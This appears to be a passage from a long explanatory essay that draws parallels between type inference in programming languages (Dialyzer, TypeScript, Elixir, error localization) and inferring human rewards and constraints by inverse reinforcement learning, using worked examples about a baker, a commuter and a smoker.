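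The method still can't rule out a constant reward, so Kim and colleagues choose, from the rewards that fit, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse. Setting a person's limit too tight may make the method rule out the true reward. The method also depends on everyone wanting the same thing, which is reasonable for crossing a grid but not for most questions about what people value.

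### Is there a principal reward?

A principal type covers all of a program's other types, so we might hope for a reward that covers all the others that fit. In one sense, such a reward exists. For people who maximise reward plus randomness, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the whole set. Leaving out its time indices, every fitting reward has the form

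$$r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s')\right]$$

where $\nu$ assigns any number we like to each state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. Setting $\nu$ to zero leaves the logarithm of the person's own action probabilities. The other rewards are shaped versions of this one. This looks a lot like type inference, where replacing the variables in a principal type produces all its instances.

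The resemblance is limited, though. The identity function has both the types `int → int` and `bool → bool`, and a caller can rely on either, but the baker's two possible rewards are rival explanations. If she cares about both sales and waste, her true reward is a third candidate with its own weights. The two rewards imply different actions once the charity arrives, whereas instances of a principal type never conflict.

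Inferred types and learned rewards also differ in where they are useful. A checker stores the type of `twice` so that programmers can later apply the function in new ways. If an algorithm learns a reward from a Boltzmann-rational person in one environment, any reward that fits the person's behaviour will do in that environment, because all such rewards rank policies the same way. But a learned reward is least necessary there, since a system could copy the person instead. Copying may fail in a new environment, and the choice among fitting rewards then starts to matter.

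### Averaging or guarding against the worst

A system sometimes has to act before the ambiguity is resolved. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing methods into three groups. The first picks any reward that fits the behaviour, which may not be the right one and often fails in new environments. The second minimises the average regret over all the fitting rewards, and the third minimises the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what the system achieves and the best it could have achieved under a given reward.

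For the baker, after the charity arrives, the regrets are:

| | If she wants bread sold | If she wants bread eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the sale | 0 | 6 |
| Use the back door | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the system thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants to sell the bread. The sale then has an average regret of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and the back door has 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the sale is better on average. A system that minimises the largest regret would choose the back door, because 4 is less than 6. If it can choose at random, it can reduce the largest expected regret to 2.4 by holding the sale on 40% of evenings, which gives the same expected regret under either reward.

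Averaging partly restores the principal reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that minimising average regret gives the same policy as maximising the average reward. This is because the best achievable score under each candidate doesn't depend on what the system does, so it drops out of the comparison, and the value of a policy is linear in the reward. In this example, the average reward gives the sale 4 and the back door 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. So once someone has supplied the probabilities, a single reward can stand in for the whole set. But that reward depends on the probabilities, and the baker's behaviour can't determine them.

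Averaging also makes the result depend on each reward's scale, even though scaling a single reward up or down doesn't change which action is best under it. If we double the reward for bread eaten, it still fits optimal behaviour perfectly, but the regret for holding the sale under that reward rises from 6 to 12. This raises the sale's average regret to 3.6, so averaging now favours the back door. If the baker is Boltzmann-rational and we know how random her choices are, we can infer the scale from how often she makes suboptimal choices, but we can't infer it if she always acts optimally.

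Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards within some range as equally likely isn't neutral, because it makes some policies more likely than others before the system has seen any data. They construct alternatives that treat all policies equally and work out the resulting average reward. For someone who acts optimally, this average is 1 for each action the person took in the states they visited and 0 for every other action in those states. In the baker's case, it rewards holding the sale and nothing else, even after the charity arrives.

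A system with no other information about her wants would therefore imitate her. Lazzati and Metelli observed the same thing in grid simulations. After they reversed the effects of the direction commands, the learned policies still tended to repeat the expert's commands.

Guarding against the worst case needs outside information too. Without a limit on the possible rewards, the largest regret is infinite whatever the system does. Suppose the designers allow any reward from −1,000 to 1,000 for the charity collecting the bread. The largest regret is then 996 for holding the sale and 1,004 for using the back door. To minimise the largest regret, the system would hold the sale on a random 50.2% of evenings, which is little better than tossing a coin, because regret counts a missed benefit as heavily as an equally large harm. A more cautious system could instead choose the option with the best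 worst case. It would always hold the sale, but it would also refuse any new option that might conceivably be bad. If the designers knew that the reward was between 0 and 10, minimising the largest regret would mean holding the sale on 40% of evenings, as before.

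## Unsound inference: accepting too much or too little

A system that always prepares for the worst rejects some harmless options, while a less cautious system sometimes accepts bad ones. Designers of type checkers face the same trade-off, and different languages settle it differently.

A type system is sound if the programs it accepts never produce the errors its designers set out to exclude. This is what Milner meant by saying that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Soundness always refers to a particular list of errors, and ML's list leaves out division by zero.

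A checker can raise a false alarm by rejecting a program that would have run without error, or miss a fault by accepting a program that fails. A sound checker misses none of the faults it is designed to catch, so by Rice's theorem it must raise some false alarms if it always halts. A checker can instead be designed to raise no false alarms, but for the same reason it will miss some faults.

Valim gives an example of a false alarm, translated here from Elixir into Python:

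```
def percentage_or_error(value):
    result = value if value > 1 else "not well"
    if value > 1:
        return result / 100
    return result.upper()
```

`result` is a number when `value` is above 1 and text otherwise. The second test repeats the first, so the function never divides text or capitalises a number. But a conventional static checker records only that `result` is a number or text, so it reports two errors.

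### Inserting checks or leaving gaps

Soft typing, which Cartwright and Fagan introduced in 1991, would accept this function and insert one runtime check before the division and another before the call to `upper`. Both checks always pass, so they only slow the program slightly. In a faulty program, a check would stop the run at the bad operation.

The inserted checks also show the programmer where errors might be, but there can be many of them. Semenova (2023), in *Mechanization of Erlang's Success Typing*, reports that a soft typing tool for Erlang was more widely adopted than earlier type systems for the language, but gave too many warnings to be useful. Suppose a program has 1,000 operations, two of them faulty, and a tool flags both along with 5% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 50 false alarms, so each warning would have only about a 4% chance of being real.

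TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, raises fewer false alarms than a sound checker would because its designers deliberately left gaps in the guarantee. They list a provably correct type system among the project's non-goals, and aim for a balance between correctness and productivity. One gap concerns arrays:

```
const counts: number[] = [3, 5];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = counts;
mixed.push("ten");
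counts[2].toFixed(1);
```

TypeScript accepts all four lines. The second line gives the same array another name, with a type that also allows strings. The third line uses that name to add a string, and the fourth crashes because it tries to format the string as a number. A sound checker could prevent this by rejecting the second line. But a simple ban on such assignments would also reject safe code, such as passing an array of numbers to a function that accepts an array of numbers or strings and only reads it.

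### Success typings

Dialyzer, a tool that comes with Erlang, is designed never to raise a false alarm about types. Erlang programmers had already written very large systems when Dialyzer appeared, and they were unlikely to rewrite working code to satisfy a checker. Tobias Lindahl and Konstantinos Sagonas described its method, success typing, in 2006. Learn You Some Erlang's *Type Specifications and Erlang* quotes their requirement that "the inferred typings should never be wrong".

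Suppose a function `f` has the type "A to B". López-Fraguas, Montenegro and Suárez-García, in *Deriving overloaded success type schemes in Erlang*, set out how the meaning of this differs between the two approaches:

```
ordinary type:    x is an A, and f(x) returns y   ⟹   y is a B
success typing:   f(x) returns y                  ⟹   x is an A, and y is a B
```

With an ordinary type, Milner's theorem guarantees that calling `f` on an A causes no type error. A success typing guarantees only that calling `f` on anything other than an A never returns a result, so a call on an A may or may not succeed.

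The difference is easy to see in a function for logical "and". It has three rules, which the program tries in order, and an underscore matches anything:

```
and(true, true)   →   true
and(false, _)     →   false
and(_, false)     →   false
```

Hindley–Milner inference, the method behind algorithm W, gives each input a single type. Since `true` and `false` appear in both positions, it infers that the function takes two truth values and returns a truth value. It would therefore reject the call `and(42, false)`.

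In Erlang, however, that call matches the third rule and returns `false`. Manning's *Dialyzer and type specifications* gives a similar call with a list as the first input. A success typing that allowed only truth values as inputs would wrongly imply that these calls can't return a value. The second rule also accepts anything as the second input, so the success typing has to be "anything and anything, to a truth value".

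Both types describe the code accurately. The Hindley–Milner type describes inputs that are guaranteed to be safe and leaves out some that would work, while the success typing describes inputs that might work and includes some that fail, such as `and(42, 43)`, which matches no rule. The programmer probably had truth values in mind, so the Hindley–Milner type is closer to the intention here, but that is because ML's restrictions happen to match how people think about logic.

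A success typing can also reflect an accident of how the code was written. López-Fraguas, Montenegro and Suárez-García (2018), in *Polymorphic success types for Erlang*, discuss a function `nth` that finds the element at a given position in a list. Its first rule returns `false` if the list is empty, whatever the position is. The call `nth(foo, [])` therefore succeeds, and the success typing has to allow anything as a position. Without that rule, Dialyzer infers that the position must be a number, which is surely what the programmer meant.

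Success typings also change what counts as an instance. A success typing covers everything the function can successfully do, so the identity function's ML types `int → int` and `bool → bool` aren't valid success typings. The first implies that the function can't return a truth value, and the second that it can't return an integer. Narrow typings like these can therefore contradict each other, much like the two explanations of the baker's half-price sale.

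### What Dialyzer reports and what it misses

Dialyzer initially treats every function as able to accept and return anything, then uses the code to narrow these types. For example, if a function adds its inputs, both must be numbers and so must the result. If another function passes it the symbol `you`, the call has no possible result, so Dialyzer gives it the empty type, `none()`, and reports an error.

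López-Fraguas and colleagues say this approach replaces the rule that well-typed programs never go wrong with "ill-typed programs always fail". They add that the new rule strictly holds only for computations that terminate, since a program that loops forever never reaches its error.

Many faults cause failure only some of the time. In an example from Learn You Some Erlang, a program fetches a number that is either 1 or 2. It turns 1 into a symbol and 2 into the decimal 3.14, then passes the result to a function that accepts only symbols. The program crashes whenever it fetches a 2, but Dialyzer reports nothing because the program works whenever it fetches a 1.

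Dialyzer can miss even a call that is certain to fail. López-Fraguas and colleagues define a function with only two rules, `f(0) → 1` and `f(1) → 2`. The call `f(f(1))` always fails, because the inner call returns 2 and no rule covers `f(2)`. But Dialyzer combines the rules into one type, in which `f` takes 0 or 1 and returns 1 or 2. Under that type the inner call might return 1, which `f` accepts, so Dialyzer reports no error. If the programmer writes a separate type for each rule, Dialyzer finds the error.

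Missing faults does less harm in Erlang than in most languages. Erlang applications often consist of hundreds or thousands of processes, and Semenova explains that letting one crash and restarting it takes less work than preventing every crash. Sagonas (2021), in *Fifteen Years of Successfully Dialyzing Erlang and Elixir Code*, says the "never-wrong" approach played a key part in Dialyzer's adoption, and notes that other approaches to typing Erlang and Elixir hadn't been adopted as widely. In a talk abstract, Lindahl (2007) hoped that a useful tool would also lead programmers to write more type-friendly code, which would let the tools find more faults.

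But restarting a process won't help if its code always tries to add a number to a string. Schimpf, Wehr and Bieniusa (2023) make this objection and present a checker for Erlang that aims for the conventional guarantee that certain errors never occur at runtime in a program it accepts. But it relies on programmers having written type signatures for their main functions, which the researchers say is already common in many Erlang projects.

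### Elixir's ranges

Elixir 1.20 also tries to report only failures that are certain to happen, but it uses a different kind of type. Its checker treats every input as if the programmer had annotated it as `dynamic()`, Elixir's version of the unknown type in gradual typing. The checker can narrow `dynamic()` like a range, whereas in many other languages the unknown type switches checking off. In `percentage_or_error`, the type of `result` is `dynamic(integer() or binary())`, which means that the value will be either an integer or a binary, the type that covers text, when the program runs.

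The checker warns about an operation only if the range and the types the operation accepts are disjoint, meaning they have no value in common. Division accepts numbers and `result` might be a number, so there's no warning. If the programmer instead looked up a key in `result`, as if it were a map (a table of keys and values), Elixir would warn, because neither an integer nor text can be a map.

Elixir narrows ranges using both operations and tests. Suppose a programmer means to write `data.a + data.b` but writes `data.a + data`. Adding `data.a` shows that `data` is a map with a numerical field `a`, but adding `data` uses the whole map as a number, so the checker reports an error without needing any annotation. Elixir passes 12 of the 13 categories in If-T, a benchmark for this kind of narrowing.

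Some tests provide less information than they seem to. In *Type inference of all constructs and the next 15 months*, Valim (2026) describes a program whose first rule handles users with an `age` of at least 21, and whose second handles other users with a `name`. Users who reach the second rule may have an `age` under 21, so the checker cannot conclude that they have no `age`. It therefore has to distinguish the values a rule surely accepts from those it may accept, and exclude only the first group from later rules.

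This work was unfinished in the first release candidate, in January 2026. Valim warned programmers to expect false alarms and told them not to change their programs yet. According to the June announcement of the final version, too many false alarms in existing code "would quickly erode the trust in the type system".

Valim nevertheless lists soundness as one of Elixir's goals, meaning that the inferred types agree with what the program does. The type "an integer or text" is sound in this sense because it correctly describes `result`, even when the checker allows a use that might fail.

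### What a sound reward would be

A learned reward could be called sound if a system pursuing it never does much worse, by the person's own standards, than it could have done. Such a guarantee has to cover cases where the algorithm is wrong about the planner.

We also need a way to measure how wrong an inferred reward is. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes the numbers but not how they rank the options, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for selling a loaf are nearly equal but only the first makes selling worthwhile. Skalse and Abate call a measure of distance sound if a small distance guarantees small regret, and complete if the distance is large only when the regret can be large.

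Their measure, which is both, takes the smallest version of a reward among those that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and rescales it to a standard size. The distance between two rewards is then half the distance between their standardised versions, which is always between 0 and 1. It is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. If we picture the standardised rewards as arrows, a distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees between them.

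Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then define how much error about the planner an algorithm can tolerate. Let *f* be the planner the algorithm assumes and *g* the person's real one. The central condition is that, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $R_2$ is what the person wants, and $R_1$ is a reward that would explain the same behaviour if the algorithm were right about the planner. The condition requires the two to be at most ε apart, even with unlimited data.

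### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which errors each of the three usual planners can tolerate. They use two standards, both stricter than requiring a small distance. The weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

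Assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational is fairly safe by the weaker standard. The inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Suppose the baker's three options are worth 4, 3 and 0 to her, and she takes them on 50%, 20% and 30% of evenings. She isn't Boltzmann-rational, because she takes the worst option more often than the second-best. An algorithm that assumes she is infers values from the logarithms of the ratios between these frequencies. Measured from the second option, the first is worth ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and the third ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. The algorithm identifies the best option correctly, but if that option became unavailable, a system using this reward would choose the worst.

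By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann assumption tolerates only an error about how random the person is. If the baker responds half as strongly to differences in value as the algorithm assumes, the algorithm infers values of 2, 1.5 and 0 instead of 4, 3 and 0, which are still in the right order. The assumption that the person plans to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness similarly tolerates only an error in the size of the bonus.

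An algorithm that assumes people act optimally treats the actions it observes as the complete set of best actions. If the person's real planner produces a different set in even one state, the inferred reward has different best policies from the true reward.

A drawback of the Boltzmann assumption's tolerance is that the algorithm does not detect when the assumption is wrong. Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly what a Boltzmann-rational person would follow under some reward, much as Dialyzer's type `any()` fits every expression. A perfect fit between the inferred reward and the behaviour is therefore no evidence that the person is Boltzmann-rational.

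### Small errors with large effects

An algorithm also has to assume a discount rate and a set of transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in either can have very large effects on the inferred reward. For all three planners, if the discount rate is wrong by any amount, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is within any given distance below 0.5 of the true one. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

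Suppose the baker values taking an order at 1 and declining it at 0. She discounts at 0.90, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. One reward that fits her behaviour under that assumption is a loss of 909 today and a gain of 1,000 tomorrow, since −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1. At her actual rate, this reward makes the order worth −909 + 900 = −9, so a system that used both would decline orders she wants to take. A smaller error in the discount rate would have the same effect with larger sums.

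Discount rates are often just convenient guesses. Skalse and Abate also point to extensive evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor. Hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then levels off, describes their behaviour better. If so, no value of γ is exactly right.

Errors about the behaviour can matter as well. If the baker is Boltzmann-rational and values the sale at 0.01 more than the back door, she holds the sale on 50.25% of evenings. If she valued the back door more by the same amount, she would hold the sale on 49.75% of evenings. An observer would need roughly 150,000 evenings to tell these rates apart reliably, yet the two rewards are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward.

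The last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance doesn't measure how much the person cares. The baker would hardly notice if a system got a preference of 0.01 backwards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and suggest ruling these out by setting a minimum size. The result about discount rates also depends on which rewards the algorithm may consider. Skalse and Abate note that if only one kind of step can earn reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best. An error in it may then be harmless, but few human aims are that simple.

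These theorems concern guarantees, so they don't show how often large errors occur in practice. In 2021 experiments cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about the planner can cause large errors in the reward, but that these errors can shrink as the assumptions improve. Better models of human behaviour are therefore worth having even if none is perfect.

### Constraints that are too strict or too loose

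An inferred constraint on behaviour can err in the same two directions as a type checker. It can be too strict and forbid something the person wouldn't have minded, or too loose and allow something they would have objected to.

Recall the woman who always takes the long route to work, worth −8, although a short route would be worth −5 if it were open. A delivery robot that has learned from her must decide whether the short route is forbidden. Avoiding it costs 3 per trip. Let *p* be the probability that there really is a ban, and *K* the harm done by breaking it. The robot should take the long route if

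$$p \times K > 3$$

If *K*, the loss from breaking the ban, is 300, the robot should avoid the short route even if the chance of a ban is only 2%. If *K* is 4, the robot should take the short route unless the chance is above 75%. The woman's record may help to estimate *p*, but it gives little information about *K*, since she never took the short route. Erlang programmers can accept a checker that misses faults partly because restarting a process makes *K* small, but someone who infers a constraint from behaviour has to find out how large *K* is from another source.

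The two errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. A programmer sees a type checker's false alarm at once and can decide whether to change the code. But a robot that wrongly avoids the short route just arrives a little later each day. Its owner may not notice, and the robot never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. A constraint that is too loose is more likely to be noticed, but only after the harm has happened.

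Gaps in a constraint are also more dangerous when a system searches for the best action. TypeScript's gap with arrays is tolerable because programmers rarely fall into it and have no reason to look for it. `discount` has a similar gap, because `discount(100, -5)` is well typed but returns 600, six times the full price. A cashier would hardly ever enter a rate of −5, so a shop could use the function for years without trouble. But if a system set its own rates to maximise takings, with only the inferred type as a constraint, it would choose the most negative rate it could.

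## Telling mistakes from intentions

A cashier who enters a rate of −5 has almost certainly made a mistake, but nothing in the code of `discount` conflicts with that rate. In other programs, two parts do conflict, and the programmer has to work out which one is wrong:

```
def f(x):
    return x + 1

f("3")
```

Python can't add 1 to text, so this program fails. The programmer may have meant to write `f(3)`, or may have meant `f` to convert text to a number first, in which case the mistake is in the function. Type inference can prove that the function and the call conflict, but the proof doesn't show which to change. *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (Kopinsky, Pientka and Si, 2024) calls this problem "inherently ambiguous", because nobody can be certain what the programmer intended.

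### Finding the faulty line

Most compilers report the place where unification fails, which depends on the order in which they work through the program. Zhang, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *SHErrLoc*, give an example in Haskell, a function that should compute factorials:

```
fac n = if n == 0 then 1
        else n * fac (n == 1)
```

The programmer typed `==` instead of `-` near the end of the second line. The compiler starts with the call `fac (n == 1)`, whose argument is a truth value, and infers that `n` must be a truth value too. It then reaches `n == 0` on the first line and wrongly reports the 0 as the error, because 0 isn't a truth value.

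Another approach is to look for the smallest correction. Pavlinovic, King and Wies (2014), in *Finding Minimum Type Error Sources*, use this OCaml program:

```
let f x = print_int x in
let g x = x + 1 in
let x = "hi" in
f x;
g x
```

The functions `f` and `g` both need an integer, but `x` is text. Changing the definition of `x` fixes the program in one edit, whereas keeping the text means replacing both `f` and `g`, so the method selects `x` as the part to change. It turns each part of the program into a type constraint with a weight, and a solver finds the set of constraints with the lowest total weight that can be removed to leave the rest consistent. Designers can prevent the solver from removing some constraints, such as those from the standard library or the programmer's annotations.

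Pavlinovic and colleagues tried this on 20 student programs, giving larger expressions larger weights and using each student's later fix to locate the true error. Their method found the exact location in nine programs and missed it completely in three, while OCaml's compiler found it in five and missed it completely in six. In the remaining programs for each tool, the reported location was close enough to be helpful.

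In the case of `f("3")`, counting edits gives a tie, since one change to either the call or the function is enough. Zhang and Myers (2014), in *Toward general diagnosis of static errors*, also use evidence from the parts of the program that work. They assume that code is mostly correct, so an expression that many consistent parts of the program rely on is probably not the mistake. SHErrLoc, the tool they developed from this idea, looks for a set of suspect expressions *E* that explains every conflict and has the lowest cost,

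$$|E| + c\,k_E$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of suspects, and $k_E$ is the number of consistent chains of constraints that pass through them. The constant *c* worked best at 1/3. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that every expression has the same small, independent chance of being wrong.

Suppose the program also contains the calls `f(4)`, `f(10)` and `f(25)`. Marking `"3"` as the error carries a penalty of 1. Marking the addition inside `f` carries a penalty of roughly 1 + 3/3 = 2, because three consistent calls rely on it, so the tool selects `"3"`. If the other calls were `f("4")`, `f("10")` and `f("25")`, the penalty would be 4 for marking all four pieces of text and only 1 for marking the addition.

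SHErrLoc located the error in 96% of 336 student OCaml programs, compared with about 75% for OCaml's compiler and about 80% for an earlier tool, Seminal. The evidence from working code mainly reduced the number of equally ranked suggestions. Without it, the average number rose from 1.7 to 5.6, while accuracy fell only to 93%.

SHErrLoc's failures all involved several interacting errors. In some of them, the programmer had made a similar mistake more than once, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Knowing which mistakes people tend to make can help locate errors. In a test on Haskell programs, the Helium compiler located 14 errors that SHErrLoc missed. In 12 of these, students had confused the operator that joins two lists with the one that adds an element to the front of a list. Helium's designers knew this mistake was common and had written a rule for it. *Learning to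 Blame* (Seidel, Sibghat and Chaudhuri, 2017) uses data to learn where novices go wrong, and reports accuracy 16 percentage points above SHErrLoc's and 28 above OCaml's.

A tool can also let the programmer decide which part of the code is wrong. *Precise Explanation of Success Typing Errors* (Sagonas, Silva and Tamarit, 2013) extends Dialyzer to show the smallest set of code fragments that together produce a conflict. In one example, a program calls a function with 0, but the function accepts only 42. The extended tool highlights the call, the 42, and the test that fixes the value at 0, and leaves out the unrelated code that computed the value. This avoids wrongly guessing which fragment is the mistake, but Zhang and colleagues note that programmers often find such explanations long and hard to follow.

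### Treating rare behaviour as a bug

Code can also break a rule that nobody wrote down. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) infers such rules from operating system source code by treating each line as evidence of what its programmer believed. For example, one Linux driver checks whether a pointer called `card` is null, meaning that it points to nothing, and if it is, tries to read data through it. The check implies that the programmer believed the pointer was null at that point, while the read implies a belief that it wasn't, so at least one of these beliefs must be wrong. This argument works no matter how common the pattern is in other code.

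Other rules need statistics. Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, but the code may not say which lock protects which variable. If programmers nearly always hold a particular lock when they use a variable, the exceptions are probably bugs. Let *n* be the number of times the rule could apply and *e* the number of times the code follows it. Engler and colleagues rank the exceptions by

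$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$, usually 0.9, is the proportion they expect. The score measures how far the observed proportion is above or below 90%, in standard errors. If the code follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000, the score is about 10.4, and the one exception goes near the top of the list of suspected bugs. If it follows a rule twice out of three times, the score is about −1.3, and the exception goes much lower.

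At first, the researchers used a cut-off to decide which rules to believe. A low cut-off produced too many false alarms, and a high one found nothing interesting. Ranking the suspected bugs worked much better, because a person can start at the top and stop when the false alarms become too frequent. Their checkers found hundreds of bugs in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD.

The paper's statistical method assumes that "Programmers are usually right". Suppose a routine sometimes fails, but only 50 of its 1,000 callers check for failure. The rule that callers must check gets a score of about −90, so the 950 real bugs go to the bottom of the list of suspected bugs. Engler and colleagues also recommend scoring the opposite of a useful rule. The opposite rule, that callers shouldn't check, gets a score of 5.3, so the 50 careful callers look suspicious.

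Kopinsky and colleagues tested the smallest-correction method on 647 student programs. It found the exact location of the error in 70% of them, compared with 90% for OCaml's compiler. The comparison favoured OCaml, because the students had seen only OCaml's messages and tended to change whatever those messages pointed to. But the method also made real errors when students repeated a mistake. Each assignment came with one test case, and students had to add their own to the same list. Many wrote several cases with whole numbers where the program needed decimals, or the other way round, so the smallest correction was to change the one case that came with the assignment. Kopinsky and colleagues point out that a type annotation on the list, treated as fixed, would have led both tools to the students' cases.

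Other kinds of evidence can sometimes make up for a misleading majority. Engler and colleagues already used function names, since a name containing "lock" suggests what the function is for. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) presents a general way to combine many such clues when inferring rules from code.

### A smoker who says he wants to stop

Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking but smokes every evening except one. A method that treats rare behaviour as a mistake would label the evening he didn't smoke as the mistake. Most people would say the smoking is the mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no algorithm could reach that conclusion from his behaviour alone.

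They begin by writing the man's policy π as the result of applying a planner *p*, which includes all of his skill, biases and bad habits, to a reward function *R*:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the man's policy in every situation, so further observation can't add anything. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

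The next step is to show that many different pairs produce the same policy. In fact, every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner could simply ignore the reward. Four of the possible explanations for the smoker are:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 | 0 | Keep him supplied with cigarettes |
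| Always takes the worst action | −1 | 0 | Stop him smoking |
| Smokes from fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
| Takes the best action, but a craving makes smoking seem better by 3 | −2 | 0 | Help him stop |

The last row gives the explanation most of us would choose. The craving raises the apparent value of smoking from −2 to 1, so he smokes even though he'd be better off if he didn't. The planner that always takes the worst action also implies that smoking is bad for him, but it implies the same about everything else he does. If he eats breakfast and phones his daughter, a system that assumed this planner would try to prevent both.

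His statement that he wants to stop doesn't show whether he does want to, because the statement is also behaviour that has to be explained. A perfect planner might say it because he enjoys pleasing his doctor, while someone who acts from fixed habit would say it out of habit.

This ambiguity is also worse than the baker's. Changing her options could resolve hers, because the algorithm already had a correct model of how she planned. If the price of cigarettes doubles and the man smokes half as many, all the extreme explanations can still fit his behaviour. For example, he could be a perfect planner who gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does at each price.

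Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a system could do if we know nothing about the planner. For any policy the system follows, however cautious, there is some possible reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, and we might hope that doing the same here would rule out a planner that always takes the worst action. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns the program for any pair that fits the man's behaviour into a description of that behaviour, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour.

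The perfect-planner explanation comes very close to this limit. It consists of a description of what he does, a reward of 1 for doing it, and an instruction to choose the action with the highest reward. The explanations in which he chooses the worst action or acts from fixed habit are nearly as short.

The final premise is that the sensible explanation is longer, because it contains information that his behaviour doesn't. It has to specify which actions are lapses and how strong each bias is. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that what people say they value can depend on the order of the questions.

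The researchers argue for this premise but don't prove it. In the NIPS reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer called it a strong assumption without enough justification, but later found their reply convincing. Another complained that the paper had no data from people, and said that existing methods perform well enough in practice even if they don't recover the true reward. This defence of existing methods is reasonable when the goal is to copy an expert, but it doesn't help with the smoker, because a system that copied him would also smoke.

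The premise could be false. If his brain really does have separate mechanisms for wants and cravings, the shortest description of his behaviour might describe them too, and the sensible explanation would then be about as short as the others. But Mindermann and Armstrong do prove that a problem would remain. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the behaviour stays the same and the description is barely longer, but the man's true reward for smoking is now 2 instead of −2. So choosing the simplest explanation can't reliably distinguish what he wants from its exact opposite.

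The result depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, but they would first have to know which pair that was. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short.

A later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts the problem with one in physics. Suppose a theory holds that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist would make the same predictions with either theory, so it makes no practical difference which is true. But an AI system that maximises the smoker's reward will behave very differently depending on which explanation it uses. A reader's comment on the post suggests that one system might infer that people drink coffee by mistake, while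 another might infer that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake.

### Adding assumptions about human error

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree on when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions. The difficulty is finding ones that are both correct and precise enough for an algorithm.

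One approach is to model particular biases explicitly. Mindermann and Armstrong describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that infers people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker pleasure worth 4 at once and does harm worth 6 a day later, and he divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*. When he decides in the evening, the cigarette is worth

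$$4 - \frac{6}{2} = 1$$

so he smokes. But if he thinks about the same cigarette five days in advance, it's worth

$$\frac{4}{6} - \frac{6}{7} \approx -0.19$$

so he would rather not smoke it. He might pay for a course to help him stop on Sunday and still smoke on Friday. Someone who discounts by a constant factor wouldn't reverse the decision like this, because five days of delay would shrink the pleasure and the harm in the same proportion. An algorithm with hyperbolic discounting on its list of biases could therefore use both choices to infer that the harm outweighs the pleasure.

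This is progress because the smoker's actions now support what he says. But the algorithm has to assume that his discounting is a flaw in his planning rather than part of what he wants, because a perfect planner whose reward changed between Sunday and Friday would act the same way. Like Helium's rule about list operators, the method also works only for mistakes its designers thought to include, and psychologists have identified many biases.

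Another approach is to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) replaces the assumed planner with a differentiable one, which a learning algorithm can adjust to match how people plan. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one, but the differentiable planner was only an approximation, and its inaccuracy far outweighed the gain. The paper recommends a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases.

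More accurate planners might reduce that loss, but we would still need assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong discuss a method of this kind that either starts from a nearly rational planner or trains on cases where the reward is already known. To apply the second approach to the smoker, we would need to find decisions where we already know what he wants, then assume that he goes wrong in the same way with cigarettes.

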